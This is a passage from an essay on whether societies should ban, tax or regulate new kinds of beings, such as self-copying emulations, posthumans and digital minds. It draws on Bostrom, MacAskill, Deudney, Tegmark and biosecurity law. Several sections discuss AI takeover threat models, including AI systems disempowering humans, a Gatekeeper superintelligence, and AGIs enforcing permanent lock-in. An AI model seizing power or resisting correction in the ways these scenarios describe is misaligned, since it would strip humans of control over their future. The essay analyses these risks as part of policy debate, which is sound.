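After another 471 years, the fitness-maximizers will own 99 per cent. Emulations could get there much sooner. If the fitness-maximizers among them double every 10 days and the others every 11, the fitness-maximizers' share will grow from 1 per cent to half in about two years.

However, over those first 471 years everyone else has become about 11,000 times richer, so they have lost only in relative terms. Bostrom distinguished this from the usual evolutionary outcome, in which the losers run out of resources and die out. He thought both outcomes would be disasters, because the fitness-maximizers would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

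A merely relative loss is harder to see as a disaster. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live would probably be delighted by an 11,000-fold increase in wealth, whoever owned the rest. The loss is enormous only for someone who also counts the good lives that the other resources could have supported. But this growth cannot continue for ever. Once nobody can find new resources, the fitness-maximizers can expand only by getting what others own, and Bostrom doubted that property rights would always protect people from much more powerful neighbours.

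### Prevent, ban or tax?

The most direct remedy would be to stop such agents from arising. Random mutation is easy to prevent, since an emulation can check that a copy is identical before running it. But new traits also come from learning, growing up, enhancement and unexpected combinations of modules. Bostrom thought a society might have to ban individual experimentation and social reorganisation to block all of these. He called the result a "fossilized world" and considered it undesirable in itself.

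Bostrom assumed that some people who already exist would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if this helped them multiply. Prevention would work only if these people somehow disappeared, and he could see no practical and ethical way to arrange that. A shield that treated fitness-maximizers as a forbidden kind would therefore have to attack some ordinary humans.

He rejected relying on prevention alone but accepted it as a supplement where it takes few resources, is ethical, and addresses a clear and specific harm. His example was a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values. He also suggested a voluntary "safety pact" for self-modifying agents. Before modifying its own mind, an agent would authorise others it trusted to reverse the change if they judged that its earlier self would not have approved. This would protect against some accidental changes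 of goals without forbidding self-modification.

Bostrom preferred taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds to banning outsourcing. He thought a ban would be crude and costly, because his scenario assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many tasks. Suppose that an emulation saves $100 a month by renting an arithmetic module and $5 a month by renting a module that chooses its friends. A ban would stop it from renting either. With a tax of $20 a month on each module, the arithmetic module would still be worth renting, but the friend-choosing module would not. If the friend-choosing module saved $50 a month, the tax on it would have to be more than $50, so officials would still have to decide which abilities matter most.

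With the growth rates above, the tax could be surprisingly small. A yearly levy x on the fitness-maximizers' wealth holds their share steady if

1.03 × (1 − x) = 1.02,

which makes x a little under 1 per cent. Nor would a government need to tax every agent without inner experience. Bostrom thought many would be harmless and some very useful, such as robots that own property and enlarge the economy. The danger comes from those that shrink the total resources available to eudaemonic agents.

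Bostrom gave three reasons why it might not be enough for people who value such lives to pay for them without government help. Powerful fitness-maximizers might steal from everyone else, openly or by influencing legislation. Eudaemonic agents might gradually change their values, or have children who did not share them. And even if a million people all wanted joy to exist in the distant future, each might spend their money on something else, knowing that one contribution would make almost no difference.

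A tax still requires someone to classify minds. An inspector might have to decide whether an emulation that loves its job is enjoying life or merely maximising output. But if the inspector is wrong, the emulation overpays and can claim a refund, whereas a shield enforcing a ban on its kind might delete it.

### Could anyone enforce the tax?

A country that taxed fitness-maximizers would grow more slowly than a neighbour that didn't, so the same arithmetic would apply between countries. It might even abandon the tax in anticipation of falling behind. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, since it would have no competitors. Its policy might include separate tax codes and, perhaps, a ban on creating the most dangerous types of agent. Elsewhere in the paper he mentioned prohibiting the creation of agents with "human-unfriendly values or psychopathic tendencies". He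 defined these types by their motives, so the ban would still let people create a benevolent digital mind or a posthuman.

A singleton could be a world state, but Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, also counted a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favored one another. He thought a singleton might interfere very little with daily life. It could even allow new kinds of being that it distrusted, because it would keep the power to intervene later. His position is therefore much more permissive than a default-deny rule.

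But he also described a drawback of a singleton. When one country adopts a ruinous system, its rivals may overtake it, its citizens may leave, and the example of better-run countries may encourage reform. None of this would correct a bad singleton, whose mistakes about which minds to permit might become permanent.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one where competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. World government could prevent this, and so could strong coordination between independent powers or a defensive advantage so great that nobody needed to keep up with competitors. For example, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to draw lots for fishing spots and move along one spot each day, and policed the system themselves. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because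 farmers couldn't reach them.

Assadi turns the three conditions into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage).

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed, and the inequality assumes that competition would prevail if all three failed. Someone who put the probabilities at 50, 60 and 70 per cent would have to accept at least a 21 per cent chance of an unchosen future. To get below 1 per cent, they would need figures of around 20 per cent for all three. Few people can reasonably be so confident about the distant future, which is Assadi's main point.

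Countries today can keep rules that may make them less competitive, which gives some reason for hope. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi notes that nuclear power is generally safer and that relaxing the rules could make them more competitive. Rules on human cloning are also similar in very different countries, even though the UN never agreed on a treaty. But Assadi warns that this freedom may be temporary. It exists because people are far richer than they need to be to survive and because technology changes too quickly for selection to favour the institutions that best suit it, and both conditions may end.

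The paper's best historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights over it. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer or was ruled by farmers, though nobody had chosen this for humanity.

This example supports the fear that competition can make life worse, but it also shows the risk of trying to control competition. A council of hunter-gatherers with the power to ban farming would have had excellent reasons to do so. A ban would also have prevented cities, writing and modern medicine, which the council could not have imagined. Assadi deliberately leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be good or bad. People who ban a new form of life because it would win might likewise be protecting something precious or preventing something better,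 and they may have little way to tell which.

### Species that spread through space

The species treaty was meant to prevent a war between humans and posthumans. Such a war is easier to imagine if people settle other worlds. In *Dark Skies* (2020), which Milligan (2024) classes as "space skepticism", the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued against settling space partly because of this risk.

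Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, had already summarised the argument. Settlers would adapt to their new environments, perhaps very rapidly with genetic engineering, until several intelligent species with advanced technology shared the solar system. Because no authority would govern them all, their worlds would face the same rivalries as independent states on Earth, but with technologies far more destructive than nuclear weapons. Fear would then probably lead people on Earth to unite under a highly hierarchical government.

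Deudney's book lists six threats from space settlement. One is "alien generation", the emergence of new species from humans, which he rated as existential, according to The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*. He proposed that states prohibit colonies on Mars and the asteroids, as Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* reports. The ban would apply to an act, founding colonies, but one of its purposes is to prevent new kinds of being.

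The philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, extended the argument to space colonization in a 2018 article for Nautilus. Species with different minds, emotions and languages would struggle to understand one another's intentions, and some might doubt that others were conscious at all. Each would build defences because it couldn't trust its neighbours, and the neighbours would mistake these for preparations to attack. People on Earth can often escape this mistrust by submitting to a common government. But a signal from the planet Gliese 581 d takes about 20 years to reach Earth, so a government here would learn of a war there too late to stop it.

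Torres thought that deterrence would also fail. A threat to retaliate works only if the victim can identify the attacker, which would be hard among billions of species, and a powerful enough first strike could leave nobody to retaliate. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes what Torres wrote about delaying colonisation in the academic version of the argument: "the longer the delay, the better".

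### Would distance cause war or prevent it?

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in a war between stars. An invader would have to cross an immense distance to fight people who already had all their industry there, and could far more easily take one of the billions of undefended stars. Torres had mentioned weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculated that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns into energy would release.

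Distance is a good answer to fears of conquest but a less complete answer to fears of extermination. It could make policing or occupying another planet impossible, because a government has to send messages and officers in both directions. But a surprise attack could still be possible, since someone who wanted to eliminate a possible future enemy would only need to send a missile one way.

Deudney was mainly concerned with the solar system, where signals take only minutes or hours. Attacks would be easier there, but so would diplomacy, inspection and a common government. The Space Review article adds that asteroids, which play a large part in Deudney's scenarios, make poor weapons because they are hard to aim and observers can track them years in advance. It also argues that he never compares the risks of settlement with those of staying on Earth. A nuclear war that killed everyone on Earth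 would not end humanity if self-sufficient settlements survived elsewhere.

Ćirković also expected beings who were no longer biological to lose the aggression that natural selection gave humans. This is less convincing, partly because he thought, elsewhere in the same paper, that an agent devoted to making spaceships would easily defeat one devoted to making paperclips and would spread its own values through the universe. This would be selection among artificial agents, which is very close to what Bostrom feared.

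Deudney gave one specific reason to think that biological difference adds to the danger. If everyone in a war is human, anyone who releases a germ that kills all humans risks dying too, but members of a different species might be safe. In *Dark Skies* (2023), a critical review, the blogger Bayesian Investor replied that smallpox devastated the Americas although everyone involved was human, and that the speed of developing defences matters more than the degree of divergence. Ćirković observed that many germs infect several species. Neither reply covers a digital population, which no germ could infect. Still, a human group with a secret vaccine would have much the same advantage, so a rule about biological weapons would address the danger more directly than a rule about species.

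Distrust can also arise within a single species. Bayesian Investor's full review points out that the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with annihilation for decades, while humans and cats get on quite well. The review also counts only about 11 years of war between Britain and its settler colonies in four centuries, but that is weak evidence about species that can no longer understand each other.

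Ćirković's strongest objection is that the case against diversity in space would apply equally on Earth. People who stay here may also alter their bodies and minds, and they will live much closer together. If diversity inevitably leads to war, governments should suppress it everywhere, but he thought that attempts to impose uniformity had caused history's worst atrocities. Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, similarly faults Deudney for saying too little about the coercion needed to keep everyone on Earth for centuries. A government able to do that might be as dangerous as the hierarchical one Deudney hoped to avoid.

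### Are changed descendants a disaster?

Deudney's argument rests only partly on war. According to Fenwick, he compares letting descendants become a very different species to extinction, and hardly considers whether their lives might be good. The economist Robin Hanson has criticised this kind of attitude. He argued in 2023 that most fear of AI is really fear of a changed future. Even without AI, he says, distant descendants would probably have strange values and would hold all the power, since every generation eventually hands over to the next. He regards AI systems as descendants too, because people make them and they inherit much from human culture. If he is right, someone who accepts that human descendants will be strange needs a reason to reject AI systems that are strange too.

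Children usually take over as their parents age and die, whereas AI systems might take over within a few years and by force. Objecting to being killed isn't prejudice against the killer's values. Hanson's criticism also has little force against the worry about Bostrom's outsourcers, which is that they wouldn't be conscious. It is stronger against the worry about a future of all work and no fun, since the workers might be content, and strongest against the view that a change of species is a loss in itself.

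But doubts about consciousness can also mask prejudice. Torres expected species to doubt one another's inner lives, and a government that disliked a new kind of mind could easily persuade itself that such a mind was not conscious. To restrict beings on this ground, officials would need the kind of evidence they would also accept if it showed that an unfamiliar being was conscious.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined both the fear and the wish to control in a series of essays, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). He began with Timothy Treadwell, who loved wild bears and lived among them in Alaska until one killed him. Carlsmith admired Treadwell's gentleness towards creatures so unlike himself, but the bears were still dangerous, and people who are open to new minds still need to find out what those minds will do.

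Carlsmith was equally worried about the opposite mistake. If a future shaped by slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless, the argument for controlling AI systems would also justify controlling one's neighbours and grandchildren, whose values differ slightly from one's own. Taken far enough, it would give everyone a reason to seize power before anyone else did. He wanted people to keep the habits of liberal societies, in which those who disagree respect one another's boundaries, compromise and share power.

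Carlsmith also considered C. S. Lewis's warning that a generation able to shape its descendants as it pleased would rule over them. He did not think that influencing the future is always tyranny. Brainwashing someone who already exists violates a boundary, but a new agent has no earlier values to override, and whoever makes it will influence its values somehow. This parallels the difference between banning the creation of a being and acting against one that exists. The lack of earlier values doesn't justify giving a new being any values one likes, since a maker could design a willing slave.

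Bostrom's singleton comes close to this line. In a note, he suggested that it might keep control across space by giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on to any offspring. This might resemble a good upbringing if the laws only forbade murder and theft, but if they also forbade new kinds of mind, no descendant would want to repeal that ban, however good the reasons became.

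### When would a ban work better than a tax?

A tax works only on agents that the government can force to pay. An agent capable of seizing power could refuse, so banning the creation of such agents makes sense. This is the best case for Bostrom's exception. But the reason for the ban depends on an agent's abilities and goals, so it would apply equally to an AI system, an emulation or a heavily enhanced human.

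A ban on conscious digital minds could backfire, because companies might use unconscious systems instead, roughly as in the outsourcing scenario. This might be harmless as long as humans owned the systems and spent the proceeds on things they enjoyed. But if the systems came to control most of the world's resources for their own ends, the ban would have removed the conscious digital minds that might have competed with them. A ban on altered humans would also fail to cover unaltered people who wanted only to multiply their wealth.

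An ordinary tax would also fail against very rapid copying, because an emulation could multiply enormously before its first annual bill. The government would have to limit copying instead, and that limit could apply to emulations that love music as well as to those that care only about multiplying. At growth rates of 2 and 3 per cent a year, officials would have centuries to try a tax, measure its effects and adjust it.

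## How could a ban on kinds close off posthuman and plural futures?

A mistaken ban on creating a kind of being is harder to correct than a mistaken tax, because a wrongly taxed agent can claim a refund. If the ban works, the forbidden beings never exist, so they can't complain, and people may never learn what they have given up.

### How a ban can protect itself

Suppose a world government decides that digital minds are too dangerous to create and builds a system to stop anyone from making one. Its legislators, all biological humans who have never met a digital mind, first have to define the minds they will accept, using the concepts they have. If they choose a default-deny rule, which bans every kind of mind not explicitly allowed, they also exclude the kinds they failed to imagine.

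The shield then enforces this definition everywhere, which removes a common way to discover that a ban was unnecessary. Fears about children conceived by IVF faded because some countries allowed it and the children grew up healthy. If a shield had prevented IVF worldwide, those fears might have lasted. The operators of a shield against digital minds would probably credit it for every year without a digital catastrophe, even if digital minds were harmless.

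A successful ban on a kind of being also leaves no members of that kind to argue against it. Women campaigning for the vote, by contrast, could organise, testify and embarrass the politicians who called them incapable. Humans could argue for the excluded beings, as lawyers already do for animals, but unlike those lawyers, they would have no existing being to point to as evidence.

Everyone who later reviews the ban will belong to an approved kind. If 30 per cent of humans and 90 per cent of digital minds would vote to lift it, an all-human electorate would keep it with 70 per cent of the vote, but an electorate that was half digital would lift it with 60 per cent. Neither electorate is impartial, since digital minds would be voting on whether to allow their own kind, and they could soon hold nearly every vote by copying themselves. The kinds that exist when the ban begins will probably keep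 approving of it.

### Why advanced AI could keep the rule in place

Most laws don't last, because lawmakers die, later generations think differently, and new technology or foreign armies upset the old order. These limits on how long a law can last might disappear once people have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that humans can.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the fullest case for this in *AGI and Lock-in*. They call a feature of society locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill summarises how this could happen. A dominant government trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. The government gives the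 AGI the power to do so, for example by making every police and military robot obey the AGI. It also stores copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reloads the original to check that the working AGIs haven't drifted from their initial goals as they learn. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution.

Storing copies makes accidental loss extremely unlikely. If there are ten copies, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction in a given year, the chance of losing all ten in that year is

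0.01^10 = 1 in 10^20.

Reloading an AGI's original version matters more for a ban on kinds. British judges decided that a 1990 Act covered cloned embryos, although its definition mentioned only fertilisation. A court could similarly decide that an old ban on "machines" was never meant to cover an emulated person. But an AGI that always consulted its original version would give the answer it would have given on its first day.

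A ban could be locked in without a world government. One country could do it within its own borders, and two rivals could bind themselves by treaty if each could verify that the other's enforcement AIs were loyal to the treaty.

People could even stop wanting to change the rule. If medicine stopped people from ageing, the legislators who wrote the ban might still be in office centuries later. Parents might choose their children's values. A dictatorship could design citizens to approve of it, and would then have little need to spy on them. Forethought also warns that people who can edit their own beliefs may face social pressure to make their hatred of an unpopular view unshakeable, and a community could do the same with its disgust at digital minds. The physicist Max Planck thought that science usually advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral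 progress works the same way, it needs new people whose opinions nobody has fixed in advance.

A short ban could turn into a permanent one. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for only 10 years but use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a ban has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing at its first renewal. If the chance stays the same each time, the ban has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving 50 renewals. But if its enforcers use each period to halve the chance of lapsing at the next renewal, it has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

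Holden Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he listed this idea among the weakest points of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and his co-authors analyze it more thoroughly, but they still assume that engineers can reliably make a constitution an AGI's goal, and that a government would trust the AGI with the police and the army. If the engineers got the goal wrong, the result could be much worse than a stable ban. MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will happen either. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover.

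### Tegmark's Gatekeeper

The physicist Max Tegmark imagined a shield of this sort, which he called the Gatekeeper, in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. As Conn (2017) summarises it in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, people create a superintelligent AI whose goal is to prevent another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. Helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans are common, and human-machine cyborgs exist, but technological progress is "forever stymied".

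The Gatekeeper enforces a tolerant rule based on capability. It would allow an emulation of an ordinary person, which a ban on digital minds would not. But it closes off every future whose inhabitants are far more intelligent than humans, whether they are digital, biological or a mixture. People also lose any cures and inventions that the blocked progress would have brought. Only the Gatekeeper is intelligent enough to judge whether a second superintelligence would be safe, but its goal gives it no reason to make that judgment.

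In "1984", another of Tegmark's scenarios, a human-led surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. Most people would prefer to live under the Gatekeeper, but the Gatekeeper could be harder to end, because a surveillance state depends on thousands of officials who might change their minds or lose their nerve.

### How much could one mistaken ban cost?

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, distinguished between raising the chance that people survive this century without a near-total loss of value and making the future better if they do. MacAskill thinks that survival is more than 80 per cent likely, but that the future would then be less than 10 per cent as good as the best people could feasibly achieve. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 per cent, guaranteeing survival would add 2 per cent of the best feasible value, while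 making the future as good as possible if people survive would add 72 per cent.

A ban may improve the chance of survival and make the future worse. Suppose it raises the chance of survival from S₀ to S₁, and leaves survivors with a fraction f of the value they would otherwise have had. On this measure it is worth having only if

f ≥ S₀/S₁.

A ban that raises the chance of survival from 80 to 90 per cent must preserve at least 89 per cent of the future's value to be worthwhile. A permanent ban on digital minds could easily fail this test if they would otherwise have made up most of the population. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because digital beings can reproduce quickly, use less energy, live in many more environments and travel between stars more easily.

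MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simple model to show how a single flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. The model multiplies several factors, each between 0 and 1, to get the value of the future. For example, six factors might score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. If the third factor measures whether society allows the right kinds of mind, raising it to 0.9 would make the future 30 times as valuable. One possible error they list is that a broadly liberal society bans the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or likely to undermine the social order, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

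This result depends on multiplying the factors. With averaging, the same improvement raises the score only from 0.78 to 0.93. Multiplication is plausible for goods that depend on each other, since freedom is worth little to someone in constant agony. It is less plausible for kinds of being, because a friendship between two humans would presumably be just as good in a world without digital minds.

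The model's factors also can't be negative, a problem that *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises. People might fill the universe with suffering wild animals, or with digital beings whose interests they ignored, and such a future could be worse than an empty one. A ban on digital minds would prevent some of these futures.

MacAskill accepts that people could give digital beings too few rights or too many. If humans own digital beings like software, those beings may have much worse lives than they could have had. If digital beings have full voting rights, they may soon control nearly everything, which would be a catastrophe on views that give special importance to human values. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like, which is a reason to avoid making either choice permanent.

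Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, denies that a society could make up for a forbidden kind by having more of an approved one. Theories that simply add up well-being imply that it could. The draft compares two worlds of equal size. In Variety, everyone leads an excellent life but no two lives are much alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is a copy of the best-off person in Variety. Most theories rank Homogeneity higher because its total well-being is higher. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, partly because few people who could live for an extraordinarily long time would choose to spend it all repeating one perfect experience.

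In his theory, an experience adds less value when many similar ones already exist. As a rough illustration, let n billion good lives of one kind be worth

100 × (1 − 2^(−n)).

Ten billion lives of a single kind have a total value of about 99.9, while five billion lives of each of two very different kinds have a total value of about 194. A ban on the second kind would remove nearly half of that value, and adding more lives of the first kind could never raise the total above 100.

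But the theory normally counts types of experience, so a species or a material may be the wrong unit to count. An emulated accountant might have almost the same experiences as a human one and so add little variety. Forethought also worries about the opposite danger, that cheap copying could fill the world with replicas of whichever happy mind costs least to run. A ban on digital minds would prevent this, but so would a limit on identical copies, which would allow more variety. *The Reified Referent* questions whether variety is valuable in itself. It suggests that variety may be useful mainly for exploration, and warns that pursuing it could widen the range of suffering.

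### Does anyone lose if a kind never exists?

Many people will object to these calculations on the grounds that nobody can wrong a being who never exists. If a ban prevents all posthumans from existing, no posthuman's life has gone worse. *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review of MacAskill's work, points out that future people's existence depends on those alive now. This makes them unlike a stranger in need, who will suffer if nobody helps.

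This is a good answer to the claim that a ban violates the rights of unborn kinds, but it doesn't justify making the ban permanent. The ban also restricts people who do exist, such as someone who wants to become posthuman. And people who might be born in the year 3000 don't exist either, so by the same argument they wouldn't count, even if they were human. A supporter could still defend the ban as a way to protect people alive today, whom a hostile digital mind might kill. But that doesn't justify today's legislators deciding for later generations, who could renew the ban to protect themselves.

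Other people want the future to be human. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse calls such "humanity forever" views coherent and "not totally doomed". He also says that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not be bleak, since it could still be far better than the present. *Better Futures* describes one such future, a "common-sense utopia" where a hundred billion people are very happy, free to live almost as they like, and at peace on a restored Earth or beyond it.

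The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects that longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, implies that a peaceful and ecologically balanced paradise lasting hundreds of millions of years would be a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. The charge is partly fair. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition, if a near-best future is more than twice as good as some other future, a 50-50 gamble between the near-best future and extinction is better than the certainty of the other. They admit that this can seem wrong when the other future is wonderful, and they add that taking the gamble might still be immoral. Preferring the guaranteed paradise doesn't seem unreasonable.

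A preference for a human future gives people a strong claim over how they live and some claim over what they create, but much less right to bind people a thousand years later who may want something else. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

### Is the present range of minds the best one?

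Some support for a ban may come from a mere preference for the way things are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect this bias, using a safe and affordable method of increasing human intelligence as their main case. Under their test, someone who thinks that both more and less of a quality would be bad needs to explain why the present amount is the best. According to a passage quoted on the page *Reversal Test*, if a quantity can take many values, and few of them are better than the values close to them, it would be a strange coincidence if the actual value were one of those few.

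Someone who opposes new kinds of people would hardly want fewer kinds, such as a world with no very tall people or nobody who thinks in an unusual way. Yet the present range of minds and bodies is partly an accident. Neanderthals lived alongside modern humans until about 40,000 years ago. If they had survived, few people today would say that the world would be better if they had never existed, or that one is the right number of human species.

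The test does not count against the ban on mirror bacteria, because the ban's supporters would gladly have fewer dangerous germs as well as no new ones. It is also less reliable when a change comes in one large step. Intelligence varies by degrees, but there may be no gradual series of beings between a human and a digital mind that copies itself in minutes, so considering a small change in the range of minds is little help in judging one that large.

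*Reversal Test* also allows that people can meet the burden of proof. Removing some existing people would be an atrocity, and adding very different minds could break institutions designed for humans, so someone can consistently oppose both. But institutions can adapt, so this explanation supports slow change better than permanent refusal. The test is also little help in judging the risks of moving from one state to another. A wider range of minds might be better in the end even if trying to create one this year would be reckless.

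### A ban that is right today

A small example shows how a ban can be right now and still cost nearly everything later. Suppose that a new kind of being has a 10 per cent chance of costing 100 units of value and a 90 per cent chance of gaining 5. Nobody can yet tell which case is true. The expected value of allowing it now is

0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 5 = −5.5.

A permanent ban is worth 0, so banning the kind is better than allowing it, even though it will probably turn out to be harmless. But suppose that people ban it until they can tell the two cases apart, and then allow it only if it is harmless. They avoid the loss and keep the gain, so the ban is worth

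0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

If there is only a chance s that anyone will ever lift a ban on the harmless kind, it is worth 4.5s.

Suppose that lock-in makes s 2 per cent. The ban is then worth 0.09. It was still the right decision on the day it began, since allowing the kind in ignorance was worth −5.5, but it loses 98 per cent of the value of a ban that people could lift. At every review, the legislators could truthfully defend their vote by pointing out that allowing the kind in ignorance would have been a mistake.

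A delay loses much less than a permanent ban. If the gain of 5 would arrive evenly over 10,000 years, a 50-year wait would lose only 0.5 per cent of it. The loss is greater for people alive now, who might die before they could benefit.

Forethought recommends that major new laws include a clause requiring legislators to reauthorise them after a period such as 20 years. The international satellite network Intelsat began with explicitly temporary agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later.

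Such a clause also creates a risk that people will lift the ban too early, before they can tell a dangerous kind from a harmless one. If e is the chance of this, and s is now the chance that they lift it at the right time, the ban is worth

4.5s − 5.5e.

If a renewal clause raises s from 2 to 60 per cent and e from 0 to 10 per cent, the value of the ban rises from 0.09 to 2.15, so the clause is well worth having. It would be a bad idea if it raised both s and e to 50 per cent, because the ban would then be worth −0.5. A renewal clause also can't solve the problem of the missing constituency, because everyone who votes on renewal still belongs to an approved kind.

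### Takeover is irreversible too

Someone who wants a permanent ban can answer that lifting it could also close off the future. If one kind of being exterminated or enslaved the others, it would leave even less variety than a world restricted to humans. Humans would at least still have their many religions, cultures and ways of life. The risk also accumulates. If a society admits 20 kinds one after another without being able to test them, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is

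1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 per cent.

If AI systems disempowered or killed humans, Forethought expects that they would go on to build a civilisation of their own. That civilisation might flourish, but if its values were locked in, the kinds it excluded would have no more chance of returning than digital minds have under the Gatekeeper. If stars are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely, so a short lead for one kind might exclude all the others from most of the resources that anyone will ever use.

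This reply can be strong, as the earlier condition on survival shows. A ban that raises the chance of survival from 80 to 90 per cent must preserve at least 89 per cent of the future's value to be worthwhile, but one that raises it from 10 to 90 per cent need preserve only 11 per cent. Even a permanent ban that lost much of the future's value would then be better than none. Anyone who thinks a certain kind of being would almost surely destroy the rest should therefore accept a ban on it, however much they value variety.

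But this argument is about choosing between a permanent ban and no ban. MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without knowing in advance what that future would be. He thinks a viatopia would probably have very little existential risk, room for many moral views, and many futures still open. Banning a kind that could seize control might help a society reach viatopia, as long as later generations could lift the ban.

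The reply also applies only to kinds that could take over. A child with inheritable resistance to malaria is no more able to conquer anyone than other children. A permanent ban on everyone with inheritable genetic changes would exclude that child's descendants without making a takeover less likely.

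## Could a shield judge danger and conduct instead of kind?

A rule based on what beings do, or can do, would not prohibit the malaria-resistant child. But whoever enforces it has to tell dangerous beings from harmless ones, often before either has done anything. Biosecurity officials have faced this problem with unfamiliar plants, animals and microbes for decades, and their record is probably the best evidence of how well a shield could make that distinction.

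### New Zealand's law on new organisms

New Zealand's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996* forbids importing, developing, field testing or releasing a new organism without approval. The main test of newness is whether the species was in the country immediately before 29 July 1998. A harmless garden flower needs approval if its species wasn't there then, but gorse, one of the country's worst weeds, isn't new, because settlers brought it long before. Genetically modified organisms also count as new, as do descendants that inherit the altered genes.

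This rule bars new organisms by default based on their kind, but the Environmental Protection Authority then judges each application by what the organism is likely to do. It must refuse an organism that is likely to displace native species significantly, damage natural habitats or harm human health. It also considers whether the organism could establish a wild population and how easily people could eradicate one. If the organism passes, its benefits must still outweigh its harms, and the Authority can refuse if it has too little information to assess the harms.

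A shield's designers could copy this arrangement, but they would have to extend the definitions. The Act's definition of "organism" excludes human beings and includes any genetic structure that can replicate itself. That covers a synthetic bacterium, but probably not a brain emulation, which has no genes. An edited human embryo in a laboratory dish appears to count, because the definition includes human cells kept outside the body, but the child who grew from it would be excluded as a human being.

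The Authority can also approve a release with conditions, such as monitoring or limits on how far the organism may spread. Many of these approvals expire after five years, and someone must then dispose of the organism unless the Authority has granted another approval. This rule is a sensible precaution with a beetle, but applying it to a digital mind would mean killing someone because a permit had expired.

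One clause shows how such a law can fail. The Act treats organisms imported illegally before 1998 as new, except for a virus that kills rabbits. Farmers had spread the virus in 1997 after officials refused to allow it, and by the time the law took effect, nobody could remove it.

The Act also shows that a test of effects can work like a ban. A genetically modified crop can pass in principle, but RNZ reporter Monique Steele describes the result as an "effective 30-year ban" on using genetic technologies outside the laboratory. The government wants to change this with its Gene Technology Bill. According to the government's disclosure statement, a separate regulator would oversee modified organisms under rules proportionate to their risk. The bill had reached its second reading by mid-2026 (New Zealand Parliament, *Gene Technology Bill*, 2026), but Steele reported that disagreement between parties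 was slowing it. People also disagree about how reform would affect trade, according to Newstalk ZB's *Industry observers warn NZ is lagging behind amidst gene-tech indecision*.

A second bill, New Zealand Parliament's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Amendment Bill*, would amend the 1996 Act itself. It passed its first reading on 14 May 2026 and went to a select committee, according to Enviliance's *NZ Government Releases Bill for Major Amendments*. Its explanatory note says it would make approvals of farm and garden products more proportionate and efficient. OANZ, an organic farming body, objects in *Three Bills, One Big Picture* that it would loosen controls on new organisms.

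### How well can officials spot a weed?

Australia has tested this kind of judgment more thoroughly than any other country. It began using a formal weed risk assessment at the border in 1997. People had introduced most of its weeds on purpose (Weber, Panetta and colleagues, 2009, *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation*).

The assessment has 49 questions about a plant's history in other countries, the climates it tolerates and its biology. For example, officials ask whether it is a weed elsewhere and whether it is toxic to animals. The answers add or subtract points. Officials admit a plant that scores 0 or less, reject one that scores 7 or more, and evaluate anything in between further. They don't have to answer every question, which helps with obscure plants because nobody knows all the answers for them.

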